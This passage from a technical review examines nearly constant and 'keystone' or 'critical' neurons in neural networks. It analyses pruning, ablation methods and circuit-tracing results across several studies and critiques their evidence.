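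Another of their experiments measured how much the constants themselves matter. They removed the lowest-variance half of the neurons twice, once with the change to the bias and once without it. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 66.40% with the change and 26.04% without it, so about 40 percentage points depended on vectors that were the same for every image. After fine-tuning, the gap almost disappeared (80.99% and 80.62%), presumably because training quickly rebuilt the missing bias.

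This doesn't show that DeiT-Base has important neurons that are always on. The model uses GELU activations, so many of the 18,432 removed neurons probably had outputs just below zero most of the time. Each contributes almost nothing on average, but thousands of them together can contribute a lot.

The method also works less well on some networks. When Berisha and colleagues removed half the MLP neurons from ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier that uses convolutions rather than attention, its accuracy fell from 82.90% to 16.80% and recovered to 81.30% only after fine-tuning. They suggest this is because MLP blocks make up a larger share of that network's capacity.

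### When nearly constant is not constant enough

A small variance can be misleading when a neuron has large output weights. FLAP's score corrects for this by multiplying the variance by the squared length of the output weight vector.

In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how much this can distort a ranking. He rescaled each of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. He then compared the half of the units with the highest variance before and after rescaling. The two sets had an intersection over union of 0.35, about the one-third expected by chance. Ranking by a score of the same form as FLAP's selected the same set before and after.

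Even this corrected score measures error in a layer's output, whereas researchers usually care about the model's loss, its prediction error. Asiaee approximates the change in loss when a constant $c$ replaces the activations $a_s$ on $n$ samples:

$$\Delta(c) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left[g_s\,(c-a_s)+\tfrac{1}{2}h_s\,(c-a_s)^2\right]$$

Here $g_s$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation on sample $s$, and $h_s$ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. If every slope is zero and the curvature has the same positive value $h$ on every sample, the best constant is the mean and the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\sigma^2$. If $h$ is also the same for every neuron, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by the damage that removal causes, so Variance-Based Pruning removes the right neurons under this approximation.

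Trained networks meet these conditions only roughly. If two neurons both have a variance of 0.01, removing one with a curvature of 1 raises the loss by 0.005, while removing one with a curvature of 100 raises it by 0.5. When curvature differs between samples, the best constant may not be the plain mean, because it gives more weight to samples with high curvature and includes a correction for the average slope.

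Nonzero slopes matter especially for very steady neurons. When $c=\mu$, the slope term in Asiaee's formula equals minus the covariance between $g_s$ and $a_s$. This term shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, while the curvature term shrinks much faster, in proportion to the variance. Suppose a neuron's standard deviation is 0.1, the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the neuron always rises exactly when a higher activation would lower the loss. The slope term is then $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. With a curvature of 1, the curvature term is only 0.005. Small deviations can therefore affect the loss more than you would expect from the variance if they occur on tokens where they lower it.

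Rare deviations are also easy to miss. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on 9,999 tokens out of 10,000 and 13 on the remaining one. Its variance is about 0.01 and its coefficient of variation is 0.03, so it looks very steady. If replacing its output with the mean raises the loss by 5 on the exceptional token and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.0005, and a test on a few thousand tokens might not include such a token. Measuring the effect of the replacement on the tokens where a neuron's output is furthest from its mean can help catch these cases.

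Removing several neurons at once can cause more error than the sum of the errors from removing each one alone. If two neurons have identical activations with a variance of 0.01 and identical output vectors of length 1, replacing either one with its mean causes an average squared error of 0.01. Replacing both causes an error of 0.04, because the deviations add before squaring. Asiaee found strong interactions of this kind in the small image classifier. When he recomputed one of his scores as he removed units, instead of scoring them all at the start, the reduced network's agreement with the original rose from 58.4% to 61.4% in a test that swapped internal activations between images.

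These objections don't apply to a neuron that is exactly constant. When $c$ is the mean, $c-a_s$ is zero on every sample, so replacing the neuron's activation with $c$ doesn't change the loss, whatever the slopes, curvatures or output weights.

A content-independent neuron's output can still vary by position. If a neuron outputs 500 on the first token of each text and 1 on all later tokens, its mean over a 100-token text is 5.99. Moving that mean into the bias would add 5.99 times the neuron's output vector at every position, which is far too little at the first token and too much everywhere else. Replacing the neuron would take a separate constant for each position, or at least one for the first token and another for the rest. This also matters for massive activations, which some researchers describe as biases but which appear at only a few positions.

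Finally, being easy to remove is weak evidence that low-variance neurons are special unless other neurons are harder to remove. Asiaee fine-tuned DeiT-Tiny, a smaller relative of DeiT-Base, to recognize 100 kinds of image, and it reached 84.62% accuracy. He then removed between a quarter and three quarters of the MLP neurons in its last layer. Before any further training, accuracy was still between 83.2% and 84.6%, whether he chose the neurons by variance, by the size of their weights or at random.

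### What each kind of ablation tests

A nearly constant neuron can look essential or useless under ablation, depending on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on 90% of tokens and 12 on the other 10%. Its mean is 10.2 and its variance is 0.36.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Average squared error | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 104.4 | The neuron's average level and its variation together |
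| Mean | 10.2 | 0.36 | Its variation around the average |
| Peak | 10, the most common value | 0.40 | Its departures from its usual level |
| Resampling | Its activation on a randomly chosen token | 0.72 | The match between its activation and the current text |

The error under zero ablation is the variance plus the squared mean, $0.36+10.2^2$. The error under resampling is twice the variance, because the original and the replacement both vary. For an exactly constant neuron, mean ablation, peak ablation and resampling all leave the activation unchanged, so only zero ablation can have an effect.

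The difference between zero and mean ablation can be even more striking in later layers. Suppose that, leaving normalization aside, a later neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + a - 10)$$

where $a$ is the activation of the neuron in the table and $s$ is a signal from the rest of the residual stream, which ranges from −2 to 2 depending on the text. On a token where $s=1$ and $a=10$, the later neuron outputs 1. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero, the later neuron receives −9 and outputs 0. It would output 0 for any other value of $s$ too, so the ablation has blocked a signal that the first neuron never carried. If the researcher instead sets $a$ to its mean, 10.2, the later neuron outputs 1.2, and its output still depends on $s$.

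When zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation has a small one, the neuron is acting like a bias, because later computation depends on its being at roughly its usual level but hardly on its variation. If both effects are large, the model is using the variation, which may reflect either content or position. If both are small, the neuron may be faint or dead, or other neurons may compensate for it. Ablating similar neurons together can help test for such compensation.

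This way of telling them apart has complications, because an ablation can do harm in two ways. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call them deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in an off-distribution state, meaning one that never occurred in training. For a neuron that always outputs 10, zero is an off-distribution value, and all the damage from zero ablation comes from spoofing, since there was no information to delete.

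*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly argues that zero-ablating a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disturb later components that are relevant to it. Researchers who use zero ablation may therefore have to keep more of a model to preserve its performance.

Li and Janson's remedy is *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage on a chosen set of inputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the average damage over several values can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Finding the best constant requires training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

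Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks rather than neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. They attribute the additional effect of the other methods to spoofing.

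Under optimal ablation, an exactly constant neuron has no importance, because the best replacement is its own value. This is right for measuring what information a component contributes. But it hides any dependence on the neuron's output as a bias, which is part of what Li and Janson set out to remove from the measurement. A study of possible infrastructure units should therefore report zero ablation alongside mean or optimal ablation.

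Their results also show that replacing a component's output with a well-chosen constant often has little effect. For the median component, this avoided almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation. One reason may be that the sentences in this task are so alike that a component which varies a great deal on ordinary text varies little here. A test for a bias-like role therefore needs varied prompts, just as the original variance ranking does.

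The mean can be off-distribution too. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of all tokens and 10 on the other half, it never outputs its mean of 5. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation to avoid this problem. They suggest that each unit has a default activation when the text contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving the activation further from this default adds more noise to the residual stream.

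They also use "neurons" for the individual entries of the vectors inside attention heads, and they tested the idea by replacing a random half of these. Mistral 7B, a language model, normally predicted the next token correctly 60.05% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.30% with peak ablation, 49.71% with mean ablation and 48.03% with zero ablation. The three results are close, probably because most of these units have activations centered near zero. With resampling, accuracy fell to between 17.93% and 27.01%, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which may have made the damage worse. The ranking of the methods also depended on the model. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, zero ablation did better than peak ablation when they replaced 90% of the units.

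A neuron can have the same activation on two texts but affect a later neuron's output on only one of them. In the ReLU example, setting $a$ to zero changes the later neuron's output from 1 to 0 when $s=1$. When $s=-1$, the later neuron already outputs 0, so the same ablation changes nothing.

Causal effects vary a lot across inputs in practice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effects of individual connections between components in GPT-2 small on two simple tasks. For each input, they replaced the signal along each connection with its value on an altered prompt and computed the exact effect. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, a coefficient of variation of 0.5. With a common gradient-based approximation, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

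The choice of inputs affects which parts of a model appear to matter. Across three models and three tasks, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the inputs and searched for the important connections again. The resulting sets had an average intersection over union of 0.56. Although they studied connections rather than constant neurons, the same concern applies to ablation studies, which should report how much the effect varies across inputs. An average from a few prompts could be far from the average over many.

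### Why circuit tracing can miss constant neurons

Circuit tracing is the search for the small part of a model that performs a particular task. Many of its methods give constant neurons a score of zero automatically. The experiments on subject–verb agreement by Arora and colleagues show why. They compared pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the next word should be "are" for one and "is" for the other. Their basic formula scores each neuron $k$ by

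$$\text{score}_k = \bigl(a_k(x)-a_k(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts and $m$ is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The second factor is an estimate of how strongly $m$ responds to the neuron. For a constant neuron, the first factor is zero, so the whole score is zero even if $m$ responds very strongly. A more elaborate method, integrated gradients, averages the response over steps between the two activations. But it multiplies this average by the same difference, so it also gives zero.

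A score of zero is correct for the purpose of the experiment, because a neuron that behaves the same after "parent" and "parents" can't carry information about which word appeared. But the neuron might still push the model toward "are" in both cases, or keep later neurons in their working range. The score is no evidence against either possibility.

The usual test of a finished circuit also leaves constant neurons out of account. Arora and colleagues keep the neurons in the circuit, replace the activations of all the others with their means, and check whether the model still performs the task. A constant neuron outside the circuit keeps its normal value during this test, so leaving it out costs nothing. Their measure of success, faithfulness, is

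$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

In the "nothing" condition, every neuron has its mean activation, so the constant neurons are still at work there too.

Constant activations affect how to read claims about small circuits. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on the agreement task, with more than 458,000 other neurons held at their average activations. The experiment shows that the task-specific variation is concentrated in a few neurons, but not that those neurons could do the task without the constant background.

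When Arora and colleagues had no second prompt to compare with, they used zero as the baseline. The score is then the neuron's activation times the estimated response, so a constant neuron can score highly. In case studies with the instruction-tuned version of the model, 12 neurons, each from a different layer, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Arora and colleagues describe them as always activated and removed them by hand because they seemed to provide no useful information about any particular task.

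The evidence that these neurons are infrastructure units is weaker than it looks. Arora and colleagues don't report how much the activations vary, and a neuron can always be active without being constant. The neurons' high scores may also partly reflect what the analysis set out to explain, the sum of the model's scores for its five most likely next tokens. Raising the scores of all tokens by the same amount increases this sum but leaves every probability unchanged, since the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. A neuron that did this would look important in every circuit without affecting any prediction. Zero- and mean-ablating the 12 neurons and measuring the effect on the probabilities would help to settle what they do.

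### Constants that repair a damaged model

Experiments also provide evidence that adding constants can help a model. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) studies sparsified models, which set small input entries to zero before multiplying by a weight matrix. These models run faster because the hardware can skip the matching weights. The zeroed entries differ from token to token, and the resulting errors can build up from layer to layer.

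To compensate, Xu and colleagues add what they call spontaneous neurons, after the brain cells that fire even without a stimulus. In a sparsified model, a matrix $W$ multiplies $S(x)$, the input with its small entries removed. They add a learned vector $\alpha$ that doesn't depend on the input:

$$y = W\,S(x) + W\alpha$$

Training adjusts $\alpha$ to bring the sparsified model's predictions close to those of the original. Since $W\alpha$ is the same for every input, it can then be stored as a bias and has almost no effect on speed.

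A constant helps for the same reason as in Variance-Based Pruning. Let $e$ be the error that sparsification causes in the output of a matrix. The best constant correction for squared error is the average of $e$, and adding it reduces the average squared error from $\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$ to $\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2-\|\mathbb{E}[e]\|^2$. It removes the systematic part of the error and leaves the part that changes with the input.

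Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Original | 50% of entries removed | With constants | 60% of entries removed | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 11.62 | 9.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 11.38 | 10.42 |
| Mistral-v2-7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 6.51 |

In these six cases, the constants undid between 27% and 64% of the increase in perplexity. When sparsification removed only 25% of entries, it did little damage, and the constants made two of the three models slightly worse. The constants were trained on WikiText, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that kind of text. But they also improved results on question-answering tests in several other subjects, which adaptation to WikiText is less likely to explain. A 2026 version of *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* extends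 the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters and reports consistent improvements from adding less than 0.016% to the parameter count.

The experiments support the view that constants can be useful. They also support the view that constants needn't come from neurons, since the method works just as well after the added vectors become biases. They are weaker evidence about intact models, because the constants were trained to repair damage from sparsification.

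Xu and colleagues motivate their method by stating that language models have no small set of neurons that is consistently active across diverse inputs. The 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues manually removed are evidence against this as a general claim. This kind of sparsification removes small entries, so a neuron with a large, steady activation would usually survive it. The added constants therefore probably make up for the combined averages of many weakly active units, much as the change to the bias did in DeiT-Base.

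## Neurons that are strongly active on every task

Ji and colleagues searched 19 open models for neurons that stay strongly active whatever the task. They report that each model has a small set of what they call "keystone neurons", and that zeroing this set destroys every ability they tested. Neurons that were both active and needed on every input would be good candidates for infrastructure, but they would also have to be content-independent, which is harder to establish.

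### How the search works

The search uses four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in Chinese. The model writes a full response to each. For every unit $i$ and prompt $p$, Ji and colleagues average the absolute activation over the $T_p$ tokens of the response:

$$\bar a_i(p) = \frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} |a_i(p,t)|$$

They rank units by this average within each block, such as the query matrix of one layer, and keep only those in the top fraction for all four prompts. Then they zero the highest-ranked of these units, trying several small fractions, and test the model each time. The keystone set is the small group whose removal makes the model's abilities collapse.

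The study counts the rows or columns of every projection matrix as neurons, which gives Llama-3.1-8B 38,912 neurons per layer. This is consistent with 10,240 attention units plus two units for each of the 14,336 MLP hidden units, one for its input weights and one for its output weights. The study records the raw output of the matrix as the activation. For a unit made of input weights, this is $w_{\text{in},k}\cdot x$ before the gate multiplies it, so the unit can look strongly active while the gate is near zero and the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

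With the keystone set zeroed, all 19 models scored exactly zero on all four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), Math500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (arithmetic word problems in several languages) and EvalPlus (Python programming). Perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, varied much more:

| Model | Keystone units | Share of all units | Perplexity, intact | Keystone units zeroed | As many random units zeroed |
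|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 0.0024% | 9.70 | 1,939 | 13.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 0.0072% | 11.78 | 522 | 11.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 0.0101% | 15.74 | 19.53 | 17.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 387 | 0.2383% | 29.97 | 340 | 32.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 0.0835% | 12.42 | 18,824 | 13.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 151 | 0.0020% | 40.32 | 9,445 | 25.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 6,400 | 0.0835% | 32.12 | 580 | 47.35 |

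The sets hardly depend on which questions the prompts contain. Across five similar prompt groups, the average intersection over union for Llama-3.1-8B was 86.67%, so two sets of 30 units typically had about 28 in common.

The collapse is partly true by definition, because the masking tests help decide which units count as keystone. The experiment shows that masking a small number of units is enough to cause it, but that number depends on which fractions the researchers tried. Mixtral-8x7B has 151 keystone units and its instruction-tuned version has 6,400. Ji and colleagues suggest that post-training adds units to a set that pretraining has already formed, but a coarse choice of fractions could also produce differences like this. They also don't test smaller subsets of each set, so a keystone set may include units that could be removed with little effect on the model.

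### What a score of zero means

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model no longer gave answers in a form the scoring could accept. The other three benchmarks also require a usable written answer, so a model that produced only gibberish would score zero on all four, regardless of how much knowledge it retained.

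Zeroing Qwen3-8B's keystone units can hardly have removed all of the model's capabilities. Its perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 19%. It still predicted web text better than the intact Qwen3-0.6B, which has a perplexity of 29.97 and answers 53% of MMLU questions correctly.

One possible explanation is that errors build up during generation. When researchers measure perplexity, the model receives the real text at every position, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one, but when the model writes an answer, it continues from its own mistakes. Masking might also have damaged something specific to answering, such as following the required format. Sample outputs would help show which explanation is right.

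Perplexity can also rise sharply while benchmark scores barely change. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, zeroing random units raised perplexity on C4 from 27 to 417 but lowered the MMLU score only from 0.654 to 0.645. Some of the perplexities look unreliable. The intact Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has almost the same perplexities (11.83 on C4 and 17.77 on WikiText-2) as the much larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random units zeroed (11.83 and 17.76), which suggests a copying error. The intact Gemma-3-1B-IT has a perplexity of 299 on WikiText-2, and zeroing random units apparently improves it to 115.

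### Random units, large weights and fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that keystone units are unusual is the number of random units it takes to do the same damage. Ji and colleagues zeroed larger and larger random sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 90 keystone units:

| Random units zeroed | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 |
| 1,408 | 0.705 | 0.478 | 0.802 | 0.537 |
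| 14,272 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.398 | 0.299 |
| 43,136 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 144,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random masking does harm some models, however. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing as many random units as there are keystone units left the MMLU score almost unchanged but cut the Math500 score from 0.942 to 0.638. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Math500 score fell from 0.946 to 0.580. These models write long solutions, which give a small disturbance many chances to cause a mistake. Some of the damage on Math500 may therefore depend little on which units are zeroed.

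Large weights explain part of the effect in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Ji and colleagues zeroed the same number of units but chose those with the largest weights, the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 0.713 to 0.676. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 0.757 to 0.452 and its Math500 score from 0.748 to 0.108, which is severe damage but not a complete collapse.

The study lacks the most important control for the idea of infrastructure, a set of units that are just as strongly active but much less steady. Zeroing a unit causes an average squared error of $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, so removing strongly active units will tend to do more harm whether or not they are steady. Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B suggest that strength can matter more than steadiness, since ranking by the mean found far more damaging neurons than ranking by the ratio of mean to standard deviation.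 But the opposite happened in OLMo-3.1-32B, so this may not hold in general.

Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned only the weights of the keystone units, using 10,000 mathematics examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored 51.2% on Math500, compared with 49.6% before training and 31.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. The gain over the original model is eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The much larger gap between the two fine-tuning methods is mostly due to ordinary fine-tuning making the model worse. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved more convincingly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its score rose from 29.26% to 50.27%, compared with 45.03% after ordinary fine-tuning.

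These results would be stronger evidence about keystone units if they included a comparison with training an equally small random set of units. Updating few weights may itself protect a model from damage, whichever weights they are.

### Steady relative to their size

Ji and colleagues plotted the mean activation of every unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against its CV. The keystone units have large means and low CVs, while most other units have means near zero or vary a great deal. Units that are always on should show this pattern, but the selection method also helps produce it. Ji and colleagues selected units for high average activation, and the CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so among units with similar standard deviations, the selected ones will have the lowest CVs. They also computed the statistics on the same four prompts they used to find the units.

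Because keystone units have a low CV, they might just be large constants that a bias could replace. Ji and colleagues tested this by fixing the units' activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model generated text. They set each unit to either its mean over one of the original responses or its activation on the first token of that response. Four source prompts and two kinds of value gave eight versions of the model, and all eight scored zero on all four benchmarks.

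When replacing activations with their mean does severe damage, the usual explanation is that the model depends on how they vary. This would mean that keystone units are more than bias terms, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs their precise values at each token. The result does not tell us whether the important variation reflects content or something else, such as position. There are also several reasons to be cautious about the conclusion:

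- **The scores can't fall below zero.** Zeroing the units already gives zero on every benchmark, so using the mean might do far less damage and still get the same score. Perplexity could reveal the difference, but they don't report it for this experiment.
- **The mean might have the wrong sign.** The search averages absolute activations, and they don't say whether the replacement mean keeps the sign. If it doesn't, a unit that is always near −10 would get +10. The versions that use the first token's activation avoid this problem, but the first token may be unusual.
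- **The mean comes from a single response.** A unit's average on one algebra problem may differ from its average over varied text, which would be a fairer replacement.
- **The effect on the prompt is unclear.** They don't say whether they also replaced activations on the tokens of the prompt. If they did, a unit that is very large only on the first token would lose that value.
- **They replaced all the units at once.** The errors from 90 replacements can add together and then grow from layer to layer.

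Small relative changes can also have a large effect on attention. To score another position, a head in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies the current position's query vector by that position's key vector entry by entry, adds the 128 products, and divides by $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$. Suppose that one entry of the query is usually 20, and that the matching entry of the key is 20 higher at one position than at the others. Ignoring how the model encodes position, lowering the query entry by 5%, from 20 to 19, reduces that position's score relative to the others by $20/11.3\approx 1.8$. Its attention weight relative to theirs then falls by a factor of $e^{1.8}\approx 6$.

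Ji and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of keystone units by a common factor in two Qwen2.5 models. Scores fell steeply as the factor moved away from 1 in either direction, and much more slowly when they rescaled random units. They take this to mean that training tunes keystone units precisely. But rescaling will usually disturb strongly active units more, however precisely training tuned them. Multiplying by 0.9 changes an activation of 50 by 5, but an activation of 0.1 by only 0.01. Changing both groups by the same absolute amount would be a fairer comparison.

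### Why low-variance neurons can still be pruned

At first sight, keystone neurons conflict with the finding of Berisha and colleagues that removing a fifth of the MLP neurons in DeiT-Base costs less than one percentage point of accuracy. Both studies remove units that seem steady, but they measure steadiness differently. Berisha and colleagues choose neurons with low variance, while keystone units have a low CV. Here are two invented units with output weights of equal length:

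| Unit | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Variance | Squared error when zeroed | Squared error when set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 25 | 2,525 | 25 |
| Faint | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The strong unit is steadier by CV, but pruning by variance would remove the faint unit first. Replacing the strong unit with its mean causes 625 times as much error as replacing the faint one with its mean, so a unit can have a low CV and still cause a large error when replaced with a constant. If keystone units are like the strong unit, Variance-Based Pruning would leave them in place.

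The experiments differ in other ways too. Berisha and colleagues remove only MLP neurons, and they add each neuron's average contribution to the bias. Ji and colleagues also remove attention units, and in their main test they add nothing back. The pruned neurons are a large share of the MLP neurons but probably do little individually, whereas the keystone units are a tiny share that the researchers chose for their strong activity. DeiT-Base classifies an image in one pass, so its errors don't feed into later outputs.

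A direct test would calculate each keystone unit's activation variance on varied text, weighted by the size of its output weights where it has them. If the keystone units had some of the lowest values in the model, this explanation would be wrong.

### Critical neurons

Qin and colleagues found even smaller sets of necessary units with a different search. They gave each of 21 models a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and recorded the activations. They then added random noise to the input token embeddings 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. Finally, they zeroed units cumulatively, one at a time in that order, until perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its original value.

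This took between 3 and 45 units. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three units raised perplexity on WikiText-103 from 9.98 to about $6\times10^{21}$. Other models were much less fragile. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45 units, and its perplexity rose only from 7.40 to 101. When Qin and colleagues instead required a hundredfold increase, zeroing 1,000 units in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was not enough.

They describe the critical units in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as three out of more than 1.1 billion neurons. Ji and colleagues count rows and columns, which would give that model only about 6 million units, so the shares in the two papers are not comparable.

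This ranking favors units whose activations change a lot with the input, which is almost the opposite of looking for steady units. Critical neurons may be necessary for every text, but the method gives no reason to think their activations are constant. The set of critical neurons does seem to be stable, since Qin and colleagues found the same three units in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with 16 passages in five languages. They suggest a possible link to attention sinks, which are positions (often the first token) that receive a large share of attention regardless of what they contain.

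Three models with 70 billion or more parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks after the masking. The masked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered simple factual questions with rows of backslashes, which would fail almost any test, so the zeros are not seven independent findings. MMLU-Pro's scoring accepts only one exact form of answer. MGSM's scoring checks only whether the text contains signs of mathematical reasoning, not whether the answer is correct, and the masked models still scored zero.

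Qin and colleagues also zeroed every combination of the four critical units in two smaller models and measured perplexity on WikiText-103:

| Critical units zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | At most 18.48 | At most 13.67 |
| Any two | At most 19.68 | At most 14.19 |
| Any three | At most 24.85 | At most 30.22 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

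They interpret this as a tightly coupled circuit in which each unit depends on the others, but in that case removing one should do serious damage. The numbers look more like redundancy, in which any one of the four can perform most of the function alone. A researcher who ablated units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

The exact activations of the critical units also seem to matter less than one might expect. This table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct when Qin and colleagues multiplied the outputs of its seven critical units by different factors:

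| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.81 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Halving the outputs did little harm, and reversing their signs did far less harm than removing them. This would probably not happen if each unit carried detailed information in its exact value. The results fit better with a model that works as long as certain values are large, even if their size varies widely. RMSNorm might explain why the sign matters less, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the squares of the coordinates.

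Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found that keystone units are sensitive to rescaling. The difference might come from the models, the units or the tests, since one study scored written answers and the other measured perplexity. Neither paper checks whether keystone and critical units overlap.

Strong activity alone does not identify critical units. In the three largest models, Qin and colleagues found that zeroing up to 1,000 of the most active units did much less damage than zeroing the handful of critical ones. Li and colleagues found that intervening on the 100 most active MLP neurons had almost no effect on four language tasks. Ji and colleagues may get a different result because they rank units within each block and require strong activity on every prompt. A single ranking of the whole model can consist mostly of units from layers where all activations are large.

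### Neurons shared by several tasks

Other researchers look for neurons that many tasks share, without requiring the model to collapse when they are removed. An early difficulty was that the same neuron can get different labels on different examples. *Sharing Matters* (2024) took questions available in several languages and, for each question, sorted neurons by whether they were active in all the languages, some of them, only one or none. Neurons' categories changed with the task and the individual question, so giving a neuron a permanent label requires a rule for combining many examples.

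Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) use such a rule in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They gave Llama-2-7B multiple-choice questions on six school subjects and in six languages. For each question, they used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of the correct option letter, and kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They call a neuron common if they kept it for more than 30% of questions.

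Removing the common neurons made each remaining set more specific to its question. Chen and colleagues doubled the activations of the neurons selected for a question and compared the effect on that question with the effect on unrelated ones. For the school subjects, the effect on the related question was 2.8 times the effect on unrelated ones with the common neurons included and 4.4 times without them. For the languages, the ratio rose from 10.4 to 41.2. The common neurons therefore affected answers to many different questions.

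Chen and colleagues calculated which tokens each of these neurons' output weights make more likely. The tokens were fairly mundane: option letters such as "B" and "C", punctuation, the names of months, and words such as "and" and "to". Every question in their datasets asks for an option letter, so a neuron that promotes "B" can be useful in both biology and geography. These neurons may depend heavily on that format, and the "B" neuron might not be shared across subjects at all if the model had to answer in full sentences.

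The same concern applies to the common neurons of Li and colleagues, who also turned all their tasks into multiple-choice questions. The four tasks were classifying names, identifying types of phrase, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning, and a neuron counts as common if it appears in the sets for more than one of them. Li and colleagues intervened on 100 common neurons in LLaMA 2-7B, zeroing those that seemed to help the model and doubling those that seemed to hinder it. Accuracy fell on every task, and the average dropped from about 54% to about 33%, where guessing would give 25%. This shows that these neurons can influence all four tasks, but not that the model needs them.

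Kabakibo and colleagues use a much looser definition of sharing, based on the most active 40% of neurons in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B. A simple model helps to show what their overlap of about 70% between two tasks means. Suppose that a fraction $\kappa$ of a layer's neurons is on every task's list, and that each task fills the rest of its list at random from the other neurons. The expected share in common is then

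$$\frac{1}{0.4}\left(\kappa+\frac{(0.4-\kappa)^2}{1-\kappa}\right)$$

This equals 70% when $\kappa=0.25$. The same model predicts that three tasks would have 64% in common, close to the observed 60%. On this estimate, all tasks would share about a quarter of each layer, or some 2,000 neurons. The keystone set in Llama-3.1-8B has 30 units in the entire model, so the apparent size of the shared group depends heavily on where researchers set the cut-off. The overlap also doesn't show that a distinct group exists, because neurons that differ only gradually in how often they appear on the list could produce similar figures.

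Kabakibo and colleagues also tested whether strongly active neurons are useful. They used an existing method that speeds up a model by computing only some of its neurons for each prompt, and limited it to 70% of the neurons in most layers. Llama-3.2-3B got 11.60% of answers exactly right on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, when they kept strongly active neurons, but only 0.26% when they kept random ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was much smaller (35.69% against 29.65%). In both models, they had chosen some of the strongly active neurons for the task, so the results don't isolate the value of the ones shared across tasks.

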